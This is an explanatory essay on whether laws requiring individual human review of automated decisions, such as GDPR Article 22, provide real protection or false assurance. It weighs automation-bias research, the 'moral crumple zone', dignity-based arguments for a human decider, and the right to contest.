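# Defenses of individual human review of automated decisions against the charge of false assurance

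## Individual human review and the charge of false assurance

Individual human review is one person's judgment on one automated decision or recommendation. It takes two forms. In the first, the reviewer approves or changes the program's output before it takes effect. For example, a program scores an unemployed person's benefit application below the line for payment, and an official looks at the file and signs the refusal. In the second, the program issues a refusal automatically, and a person looks at the case only if the applicant asks for reconsideration. A reviewer who departs from the program's recommendation overrides it. Approving outputs without really considering them is called rubber-stamping.

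Many laws require a person to review individual automated decisions. Researchers who study how people work with algorithms have mostly been skeptical of these review mandates. Their objection, the false-assurance critique, is that a mandate makes a flawed algorithm look safe without making it safe, and shifts the blame for mistakes onto the reviewer. Defenders answer that human judgment has a value the critics overlook, that the critics have misread the evidence, or that people would be worse off without the mandates.

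Both defenders and critics of human review can cite a case from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, charged those who did not answer, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. The lower error rate in reviewed cases supports that requirement, but nearly half of the accusations that reviewers let through were still false. The two figures also do not isolate the reviewers' effect, since the cases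 that reached a person may have differed from the start.

### What the laws require

The best-known mandate is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them to a similar degree. An organization may still fully automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Under the legal authorization exception, which a benefits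 agency would most naturally use, the authorizing law must supply the safeguards, and the article does not require them to include these three.

The article requires reconsideration on request as a safeguard when a machine decides alone. Approval beforehand takes the decision outside the article, because a decision with a person in it is no longer solely automated. An organization that wants to avoid the article therefore has a motive to add a person who does nothing. European regulators noticed this early and insisted in guidance that the human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The United Kingdom has since added this requirement to its own version of the GDPR. Under Article 22A, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it.

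Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers, manuals and court rulings from around the world that deal with human oversight of public-sector algorithms. By oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output, which is individual human review in its first form, though his survey takes in the second as well. He sorted the documents by what they ask for:

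- Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Twelve of these also give people a right to human intervention afterwards.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, as worded in 2021, required that a human make the final decision wherever a federal decision was likely to have a high impact.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. A Washington State law of 2020 allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only under meaningful human review.

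*The right to human decision*, a paper that compares such proposals, lists the African Union, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have also endorsed some version of the idea. The mildest version lets a person contest an automated decision before a human reviewer. A stronger one lets people opt out of automated decisions in advance, and another bars machines from certain kinds of decision entirely.

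Article 22 itself may change, because the European Commission has proposed rewriting it in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the rewriting, reads it as turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, under which a company could call automation necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. The member states' governments, who negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed less keen on the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise text that appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council announced its agreed position on the package in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on October 21. It will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating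 stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the 2016 wording stands until those negotiations produce a new law.

### Trusting the machine too much, and too little

A reviewer can rely too much or too little on a machine. Automation bias, the first of these failures, is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough independent checking. It produces errors of omission, where the person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experts are prone to it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both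 veterans and beginners. Green reports a similar result from London, where police officers checking live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

The opposite failure is to distrust an algorithm that is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In experiments that Green cites, people discounted accurate recommendations as well as relying on inaccurate ones. American judges have often overridden advice to release defendants before trial, and Green thinks most of these overrides made the decisions worse. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical is therefore not enough by itself, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious of everything will catch more of the algorithm's errors but also overrule more of its correct answers.

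Two rates keep these failures apart. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Take yes-or-no decisions, where overriding a wrong answer yields the right one, and write *e* for the machine's error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false override rate. With review, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

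*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose the machine gets 10 cases in 100 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of them repairs five. If the same reviewer also overrides 6 percent of the 90 correct outputs, that spoils between five and six others, and the office would have made slightly fewer mistakes without any review. The better the machine, the less room the reviewer has. With two errors in 100 and the same catch rate, a false override rate of just over 1 percent is enough to cancel the benefit. (The sum treats all errors as equally bad. Where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment, a reviewer who makes more mistakes overall may still be worth having.)

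The arithmetic also shows a weakness in some official guidance. European regulators and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office have both warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often, but we can't tell much from the number of overrides about which outputs the reviewers overrode. An office that overrides 10 percent of outputs might be catching every error its machine makes, or overriding at random.

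### The critique at full strength

Green's first charge is that reviewers cannot do what the laws ask of them, and he applies it to all three kinds of policy. A restriction on solely automated decisions does not affect the many public algorithms that already have a person at the end of the process, and any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws. Reconsideration on request comes after the harm, and it must be requested by people who may not know that they can. Policies that rely on discretion assume that people override algorithms well, which most of the research he reviews contradicts.

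The remaining policies ask for meaningful review. None of them defines "meaningful", but Green finds three components in the guidance: the reviewer must have authority to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. He argues that judges and caseworkers mostly have the authority already but use it badly. He also cites several experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's output, which are supposed to help reviewers understand it, led people to trust its recommendations more even when those were wrong. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output, he adds, reduce automation bias but do not remove it. The EDPS adds that reviewers may avoid overriding the machine because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

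These findings reflect a structural problem, which Green takes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation." An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. It then gives the same staff a harder task than they had before, which is to check the algorithm's predictions, often without being able to see how it arrived at them.

Green's claim covers most of the research as of about 2021, and he notes an exception in a Pennsylvania child-welfare office, whose staff overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a more recent restatement of the critique, relies on a review of over a hundred experiments by Vaccaro and others. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Adding a person made the result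 worse when the AI was the stronger of the two, although the combination did bring gains when the person was stronger. This closely fits Bainbridge's irony. But the standard is a demanding one, because a combination can do worse than the better partner and still outperform an unaided official, who may be all that an agency had before it bought the algorithm.

Green's second charge builds on the first. If review does not protect people, then a law that permits an algorithm on condition of review allows its use without a real safeguard and gives the public false reassurance. His main example is overrides. Developers of risk scores cite them as a safeguard, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed such a score in sentencing. Green replies that if an algorithm needs frequent correction or leaves out something essential to the decision, the agency should fix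 it or stop using it. He argues that calling for overrides lets everybody put off deciding whether the tool should be used.

Green also argues that human review lets agencies and vendors promote an algorithm while shifting responsibility for its errors to the people who use it. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for the caseworker. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who spoke on television of a "horrible investigation," though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The officers had surely been careless, but the chief and the vendors had given them a tool with that record. The department disciplined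 a detective and a commanding officer.

Green proposes that governments adopt institutional oversight rather than simply abandon review. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, and any human review it plans, with evidence and obtain public approval.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, then a researcher at the institute Data & Society, gave this shift of blame its usual name, the "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, and who thereby protects the technology's reputation.

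One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, without the automatic protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots wrongly pulled the nose up while the other tried to push it down, and the controls did not show either of them what the other was doing. At one point the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the measurement as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water a little over four minutes after the tubes froze.

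The French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback to the crew and the crew's training. American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control." One such story mentioned further down that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this plane. Elish gives a partly institutional explanation for this focus on the pilots. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it hands over to the pilot in the specified way, and American rules make the pilot the final authority on the aircraft. If an accident arises in the handover, only the pilot can officially have failed.

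The concept applies to the benefits office only by analogy, and the analogy is limited. The pilots had minutes to respond to many alarms, while an official may have a whole afternoon for one file, or may have ninety more to get through. Elish was also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer rather than the technicians. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press took up the story only after months of inquiry had established the fault. Whether the person at the controls becomes the crumple zone therefore depends a lot on what that person could see and on whether anyone investigates before blame is assigned.

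### The critique in five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reviewers cannot reliably tell the machine's wrong outputs from its right ones, so their review does not make decisions better.
2. A review mandate is worth having only if it makes decisions better.
3. A mandate makes officials and the public readier to accept a flawed algorithm, because they believe that a person will catch its mistakes.
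4. A mandate moves blame from the people who built and chose the algorithm to a reviewer who has little control over it.
5. Lawmakers can protect people better by other means, above all by examining the algorithm before an agency adopts it.

Therefore lawmakers should stop relying on review mandates as a safeguard.

According to premises 1 and 2, the mandate has no benefit. Premises 3 and 4 describe harms, and premise 5 describes an alternative. Premise 3 depends on premise 1, because the public's confidence would be justified if reviewers did catch the errors. But Green holds that even a reliable reviewer would draw responsibility away from agency leaders and vendors, so a defender who proved that reviewers catch most mistakes would still have to answer premise 4.

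Premise 2 gets the least argument. Green comes close to stating it when he writes that a definition of meaningful oversight is desirable only if at least some of its components improve outcomes. He notes that lawmakers cite rights and dignity as reasons for review, but complains that they rarely offer evidence that review advances those values. It is fair to demand such evidence when the claimed benefit is accuracy. It is less clear what evidence would show that a procedure respects someone's dignity, or whether that respect is an outcome at all.

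### What the reviewer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers repeatedly fall into the "MABA-MABA trap," named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at." When a machine is weak at something, lawmakers add a person who is good at it and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. The result can just as easily combine a slow machine with a biased human. Lawmakers also rarely state what the person is for, so nobody can judge whether the person is succeeding. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, not all of them admirable. The last column below shows premise 1 applied to each role.

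| Role | What the person is there to do | If the reviewer rarely catches errors |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are mistaken, biased, or wrong for the particular situation | The role fails |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | It may survive, where a breakdown is plainer than a single wrong output |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or dispute | It survives if the reviewer understands the output; otherwise the reasons are made up afterwards |
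| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person and not as a data point | It survives if human attention matters in itself |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision, legally or morally | It is fair only if the reviewer has the power, information and time to decide |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | It survives, since presence is enough |
| Friction | Slow the system down | It survives |
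| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | It survives |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system, by entering facts or passing on results | It survives |

Premise 1 mainly concerns the corrective role. Most of the research behind it measures whether people improve on a machine's accuracy, but a person who does badly at that can still explain a decision or slow down a process that was moving too fast. The roles also require different powers. A corrective reviewer must be able to change the result, while one who only justifies it needs to understand how the machine reached it but doesn't need the power to change anything. Crootof and colleagues remark that someone whose function is to take the blame may only need to be present, even without any power.

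However, the list also creates problems for the defenders. The stand-in role is close to what the false-assurance critique describes, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers now fill it. A reviewer in the accountability role who lacks real authority becomes a moral crumple zone. An agency that introduced reviewers to catch errors and found that they do not may also be tempted to claim that their purpose was always to protect dignity. Crootof and colleagues warn that professionals may similarly disguise an interest in keeping their jobs as a concern that the machine needs correcting. They propose that lawmakers name the role in advance, or require those who design and run the system to name it. A mandate whose text promises protection against errors, as most of those in Green's survey do in some way, must answer premise 1 on those terms.

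Defenses of individual review differ in which premises they dispute, and how. One accepts that reviewers do poorly on ordinary cases but denies premise 1 for unusual ones, where the reviewer knows something the model could not take into account. Another concedes that today's reviewers fail but blames how agencies have designed the job, in which case premise 1 would describe a bad arrangement rather than a human limit. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about how institutions behave, and a defender can deny them by showing that a duty to review gives courts and claimants a standard to hold an agency to. A defender can also object to premise 5 on the grounds that a legislature that repeals the duty may never enact the replacement.

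Two defenses concern premise 2. According to the argument from the right to contest, the reviewer is valuable as someone who has to hear the affected person out and answer them. This argument also bears on premise 1, because a person who objects brings facts that the machine did not have. The argument from dignity goes further, since it would justify keeping a human judge in sentencing, for example, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately than any judge could.

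## The argument from dignity

Defenders who appeal to dignity think that people sometimes owe each other a human decision, and that a correct answer from a machine does not meet that obligation. They therefore reject premise 2 of the false-assurance critique, which holds that a review mandate is worth having only when it makes decisions better. Premise 2 implies that a mandate would be pointless if a machine and an experienced official would reach the same result in every case, because a reviewer would have nothing to correct.

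Dignity in this argument means the equal worth of every human being, which nobody has to earn. That definition is too thin to support a law. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago and one of the most thorough critics of the idea, complains that the word covers too much. He notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that one scholar has counted five meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions alone. He thinks the term is useful only once a fuller moral theory has given it content. Defenders have tried to draw that content from respect, from equality, and from the way lawmakers justify human rights.

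### Bearing the moral weight

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), by the philosopher Christine Susienka, is mainly about judges who sentence defendants and doctors who decide on treatment. Susienka argues that something would be lost if machines took over these decisions, even if they always agreed with the experts. Her theory rests on recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's 1977 term for the respect people can claim simply as human moral agents. It differs from admiration, which depends on what someone has done. A judge who thinks very little of a burglar can still show the burglar recognition respect.

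Her argument has five steps:

1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision can change someone's life, this respect requires a person to bear its moral weight. That means adopting the judgment as one's own and applying it to this individual, aware of what it will do to their life.
3. A machine cannot do this. It has no self-consciousness or emotions, and it does not share the human vulnerability from which compassion can arise.
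4. So if a machine decides, or if a person merely passes on its answer, nobody gives the affected person this respect.
5. That is a moral loss even when the answer is correct.

This loss differs from a responsibility gap, where a machine makes a mistake and nobody can fairly be blamed. An official might accept liability for every error without ever having thought about the people concerned. Susienka considers the duty strongest where a role already ties the two people together, as it does a doctor and a patient. She adds that even if a machine could bear the weight, it would lack those ties.

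She also thinks deciders damage their own dignity when they hand such decisions over. A judge who must personally impose a harsh sentence has a reason to ask whether the law that requires it is good. If judges and citizens stop making these judgments, they may stop asking such questions and lose their sense of responsibility for their society.

The argument depends mainly on step 2, and lotteries are a difficulty for that step. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser 2019) observes that people may prefer a fully automatic process for some very grave allocations because they want nobody's opinion about who deserves what. If the people in a lifeboat must throw one passenger overboard to save the rest, drawing lots may show the passengers more respect than relying on the captain's considered judgment. Susienka could answer that a lottery suits cases in which nobody has a better claim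 than anyone else, whereas a judge or a benefits official makes a finding about an individual, such as that this person is guilty or is not really too ill to work. That seems right, but it narrows the argument. A decision would need a human author because it passes judgment on someone, not merely because the stakes are high.

### A judge who could stand trial

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who co-wrote *Strange Loops*, had also developed with Stephen Henderson an argument from equality. They call the value at stake role-reversibility, which requires that the person judging could change places with the person being judged.

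The reasoning goes roughly like this. Citizens of a democracy are equals, yet a juror has power over a defendant. Equality survives because the juror lives under the same law, could be the defendant next year, and can judge with that in mind. A machine cannot go to prison, lose its home or run out of money for food, so it can never take the other place. When it judges a person, the power runs in one direction only. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note that this value has nothing to do with outcomes, so building a more accurate machine doesn't answer the objection. (A machine that could itself stand trial might.)

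This version requires less of the judge's inner life than Susienka's does, since even a bored juror could be put on trial. Its weak point is the word "could." An immigration officer who is a citizen will not face deportation, and a judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to claim unemployment benefit, so role-reversibility disqualifies many human officials if it requires a real prospect of changing places. If it requires only that the judge be a human whom the state might one day harm in some way, almost any official qualifies, including one who never opens the file.

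### Dignity as a human right

Some defenders go further and treat a human decision as a human right. Susienka names the philosopher John Tasioulas among the advocates of this right, and the international lawyer Yuval Shany has examined whether it is becoming part of human rights law. Shany thinks it would have to be a new right, because it is hard to derive from privacy, free expression or due process.

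Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) first distinguishes human rights from ordinary legal rights. A human right belongs to everyone, nobody can forfeit it, and states have duties to protect it, including against private companies. Lawmakers proposing a new human right usually offer moral reasons, an analysis of the problem and of the right's likely benefits and drawbacks, and evidence of broad political support. Shany looks for each of these in the laws that already contain a right to a human decision and in the documents that explain them. Two of the moral reasons concern dignity, namely that algorithms lack empathy and that they replace human beings with their "data shadows," the outlines that people leave in databases. Lawmakers also worry about arbitrary power and about people having no part in decisions about themselves.

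Shany traces the right from a French law of 1978 to treaties well beyond Europe, including an African Union convention that took effect in 2023. Portugal, Spain and Italy have included versions of it in non-binding charters of digital rights. He concludes that it is well on its way to becoming a human right, although lawmakers have seldom claimed broad political support for it, and the texts still differ on whether it is a ban, an opt-out or a right of appeal. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, for instance, protects people from significant automated decisions made without considering their views, wording that concerns being heard at least as much as human involvement.

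Shany (2023) gave a talk at Oxford titled *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*. According to its announcement, the talk mostly concerns how lawmakers have justified the right and proposes no new theory of how they should. It is therefore good evidence that governments find the appeal to dignity persuasive, but the number of governments that have made the appeal will not persuade a skeptic who doubts the appeal itself.

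Shany has since offered a moral argument of his own, about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that such weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. But those laws permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets without obliging them to. A soldier may hold fire, while the machine will systematically use all the force that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to refrain a part of human dignity. Benefits officials work in a very different setting, but they also often have powers that they need not use, such as a power to reclaim an overpayment from someone who would have to skip meals to repay it. Where the law obliges the official to act, the official has no such freedom, and the analogy gives no reason to want a human.

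### Huq's case against the right

Huq begins by asking what a right to a human decision could mean. People design every machine and choose the data it learns from, so every machine decision involves some human judgment. The right must therefore guarantee human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. *The right to human decision* raises the related concern that, as people and machines increasingly decide together, it will become harder to say which kind of decision someone has received.

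Huq then considers four possible grounds for the right, confining himself to decisions by the state, and rejects each of them.

- One ground is accuracy across the population. American law promises a tolerable rate of error and not a true result in every case, and on tasks that both can do, Huq expects machines generally to make fewer mistakes than people.
- Another is the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons. He finds the bare wish to take part too weak to support a right, and he doubts that the people who appeal to a human would mostly be those whom the machine had wronged.
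- A third is that the state owes people reasoned and individual decisions. Huq replies that officials lawfully make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a machine's designers supply reasons in advance when they choose its aims and data. He adds that human officials rely on generalizations too.
- The last is the effect on society. A duty to involve people might slow down the use of force, discourage blind trust in machines, or limit the power of those who own them. Huq takes these concerns seriously, but he thinks that audits or the breaking up of concentrated power would address them better than a right that scattered individuals must each exercise.

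Huq argues that defenders of human review assume without evidence that a human decider shows people more respect than a machine does. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, the official may judge someone in moments, take a dislike to them, or be prejudiced. The person has to describe their failings to a powerful stranger, perhaps in public. Huq suspects that many people would keep more of their self-respect if no human looked at them. He also doubts that a human decision is easier to understand, since a criminal court can baffle a defendant without legal training as much as any algorithm can. He thinks the need for a human decider may simply reflect present habits, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

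Huq tentatively proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The machine would have to learn from sound data, meet the usual standards of performance in its field, and comply with constitutional rules on due process, privacy and equality. He admits that the last requirement needs more work.

He does not want machines to decide everything. An agency should not use one where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involves an ethical judgment. This is a large exception, because he accepts that many of the questions that courts resolve have an ethical side. How likely a defendant is to offend again would be a question for the machine, but how much punishment the defendant deserves probably would not. On that second question Huq and Susienka would both keep the human judge, although Huq would do so because machines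 are bad at the task, and Susienka would want the judge even if they were good at it. (She lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, which is a mistake.)

### What defenders can answer

Susienka does not address Huq's objection about degrading encounters, but her position allows for it. She accepts that people whom the courts have treated with prejudice may prefer a machine, and she would let them have one. A defender could add that a judge's contempt hurts because the judge's regard matters and because contempt breaches a duty the judge owes. A machine cannot slight anyone in this way. On this view, Huq's hurried and prejudiced official shows that people often fail in the duty, not that they have none. The answer works as philosophy, but it offers little comfort in an office where officials fail most of the time, and a claimant there might reasonably prefer a machine's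 indifference to an official's contempt.

Huq also dismisses the hope for mercy as a basis for the right, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument suggests the reply that a person with no right to mercy may still have a right to face someone capable of it, just as a job applicant has no right to the job but may have a right to an interviewer who has not already filled it.

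A right to a well-calibrated machine can coexist with a right to a human decision. Susienka is concerned with what would be missing even if the machine were accurate and unbiased, so she can welcome everything Huq wants for the machine and still ask for a person. The serious disagreement is over whether the wish for a person is more than a preference. Shany grants, in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, that not every preference deserves recognition as a right. Role-reversibility is the best answer here, since it concerns citizens' political standing and not their comfort. Huq leaves room for it in a footnote on the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who ties the law's claim on a citizen's allegiance to the citizen's taking part as an equal. Huq says he may have no complete response to this, only that he does not find the view compelling. The argument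 seems to end there, and readers have to decide which view of the state is more attractive.

The most recent and harshest verdict comes from Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), which goes through the reasons for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that "it has failed on all counts." Adam-Prassl proposes promoting human agency instead of protecting human decisions as such, with people involved before and after a machine decides and in supervising the whole system. A defender can accept much of this. Article 22 may have done little for anyone's dignity because its exceptions are wide and its requirements vague, in which case the remedy could be a stronger duty. Adam-Prassl also wants better ways to contest automated decisions, and one way to contest a decision is to take it to a person who can change it.

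### A clerk with three hundred files

Huq's official at least looks at the person. The dignity argument is harder to apply to a clerk who approves several hundred machine outputs a day and meets none of the people affected.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish between whether a human influences a decision and whether a human appears to. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where people believe a human is involved but the machine is in full control. A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who turns away a driver for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The driver sees a human and supposes that a good argument, or enough distress, might change the result. The clerk, who has no influence over the decision, explains that there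 are no exceptions.

The clerk with the files can override decisions but lacks the time to do so. Reviewing three hundred files in an eight-hour day, without breaks, leaves 96 seconds for each. Some files will be simple, and that may be enough time to notice an obvious mistake. But it is hard to believe that anyone working at that speed could grasp what a refusal will mean for one household after another, still less feel the weight of it. Susienka herself doubts that adding a human with a signature and a power to override would protect anyone's dignity. She expects the pressure to conform to discourage overrides, and she thinks the arrangement puts more distance between the decider and the person affected. By her standard, the clerk shows respect to very few of the three hundred. This may not be the clerk's fault, since the office has designed the job so that nobody could do better.

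Role-reversibility is an argument about who judges, and a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen has left the judging to the machine. The argument seems more lenient than Susienka's at first, because even that clerk could easily be a claimant one day. But to exclude rubber-stamping, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's principle has to require that the human really decide, and it then reaches the same conclusion as Susienka's.

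Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think that the mere appearance of a person can sometimes be worth something, particularly when someone must deliver terrible news. They cite a 2019 case in which a doctor, speaking by video on a robot's screen, told a patient that he did not have long to live. The patient's family objected to how he was told, regardless of who had made the medical judgment. A clerk who had no say in a refusal might likewise do some good by breaking the news kindly and explaining what happens next.

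That defense covers a clerk who meets the applicant and is honest about having no say, but not one who signs without meeting the applicant. It becomes an objection if the applicant is misled about the clerk's power. Someone who pleads with a powerless official wastes the plea and may miss the chance to take it to somebody who could act on it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues count such confusion as a possible injury to dignity in itself. They add that the public cannot properly debate whether to automate a decision if it does not know that the decision is already automated. Here the dignity argument supports the false-assurance critique, because a mandate that produces only rubber-stamping fails to show people respect and lets them believe that somebody has considered their case.

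Conversely, a system can look automatic but depend on hidden human decisions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this "faux automation." If a conscientious official spends an hour on a claim and the computer then sends out an unsigned form letter, the official has borne the moral weight of the decision, but the claimant cannot know this. Susienka wants the person who appreciates the stakes to both make the decision and communicate it, so she would presumably find this arrangement inadequate too. Article 22 does not require a reviewer who approves an output beforehand to communicate the decision.

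### Whether people feel better treated

If a human decision shows people respect, they might be expected to notice, and some evidence suggests that they do. Huq cites work by Reuben Binns and others (2018) in which some people found it unfair in principle for an algorithm to make an important decision about someone from past data. He also reports a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but this is weak evidence because virtual care can involve a human doctor.

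Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others links fair treatment by officials, including the chance to be heard, to people's willingness to accept decisions and obey the law afterwards. Huq notes that a 2017 review by Nagin and Telep challenged the evidence for this effect. Even if the effect is real, it depends on how officials treat people, so an official who never speaks to the claimant cannot produce it.

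Other evidence favors Huq. He mentions users of Woebot, an automated therapist, who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, which she takes as a sign of how far trust between people has fallen. Neither finding concerns people who received an unfavorable official decision. None of the evidence above makes the comparison that matters for review mandates, which is how people feel they were treated when they get the same refusal from an attentive official, a hurried one or a machine.

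Even clear survey results on how people feel could not confirm or refute Susienka's philosophical claim about what the decider owes them. People can feel respected by a clerk who has not read their file, or humiliated by a judge who has taken great care. But a legislature that justifies a mandate by saying that people feel better treated is making a factual claim, and needs evidence for it.

### Which decisions, and what kind of review

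A mandate built on dignity would cover fewer decisions than Article 22 but would be much stricter. Susienka would let public debate settle which decisions need a human, but she expects them to be about liberty, health and relationships. Article 22 can also cover the refusal of a loan, yet a bank does not seem to wrong a customer in the way Susienka describes when a formula turns down a credit card application. But Article 22's exception for automation authorized by law has no general exclusion for the gravest decisions about a person's life.

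It would also cause errors. Reviewers can adopt a judgment as their own only if they are free to reject it, so an office that wants the respect must allow overrides, and some of those will replace correct outputs with wrong ones. A claimant whom a thoughtful reviewer wrongly refuses has been treated with respect but still loses the money. Susienka's central case avoids this problem because her machine and her experts agree. Where they disagree, she accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and asks only that people recognize what is lost. She does not say how many additional mistakes the respect is worth. Many people might accept a slightly higher error rate to have a human judge decide whether someone goes to prison for life, but hardly anyone would for a parking fine.

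Reconsideration on request fits the argument better than approval in bulk. Suppose the machine issues the three hundred refusals by itself and thirty people ask for a human to review theirs. The same clerk has sixteen minutes for each request, long enough to read the file and perhaps make a phone call. Those thirty may get something Susienka would recognize as respect, but the other 270 get a decision from a machine, and some will not have known they could ask for review.

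## The argument from the right to contest

The thirty claimants who ask for a human review add to the clerk's work, but they also give the clerk information. One may write that the program counted a lodger's wages as household income. Another may enclose a doctor's letter that never reached the file. A clerk who approves outputs in bulk has only the information the program had, and no particular reason to doubt one refusal more than another. An objection gives the clerk a reason to look, often shows where to look, and may add a fact that the program did not have.

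The right to contest is a person's right to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Defenders who rely on this right dispute premise 1 of the false-assurance critique, that reviewers cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The research behind that premise mostly tests people who check a machine's outputs when nobody has complained.

Limiting review to contested cases can also make a mediocre reviewer useful. Suppose a machine gets 2 cases in 100 wrong, and a reviewer who checks every output catches half of the errors. Review does more harm than good if the reviewer also overrides more than about 1 percent of the correct outputs. Now suppose the reviewer sees only contested cases, and 30 percent of those are wrong because people tend to object when a wrong decision harms them. The same reviewer could override up to 21 percent of the correct outputs among those cases before review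 did more harm than good.

The argument from the right to contest depends on who objects and what they can say. An applicant who doesn't know the reason for an automated refusal can only write that they disagree, which gives the reviewer no new information. A reviewer who trusts the machine too much may also start out biased against the person challenging it.

### An individual right alongside audits

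Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, point out that American proposals for regulating AI have mostly relied on oversight of whole systems, through audits and impact assessments. The EU combines such oversight with individual rights. Kaminski and Urban want the United States to do the same, with a right modeled on due process, the constitutional principle that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from a person. They would extend it to private decision-makers such as lenders and employers. They treat the ability to challenge a significant decision as part of the rule of law, and they intend the right to supplement systemic regulation. An audit may find that a program wrongly refuses 5 percent of applicants, but it won't usually identify them, and it doesn't reverse the refusals.

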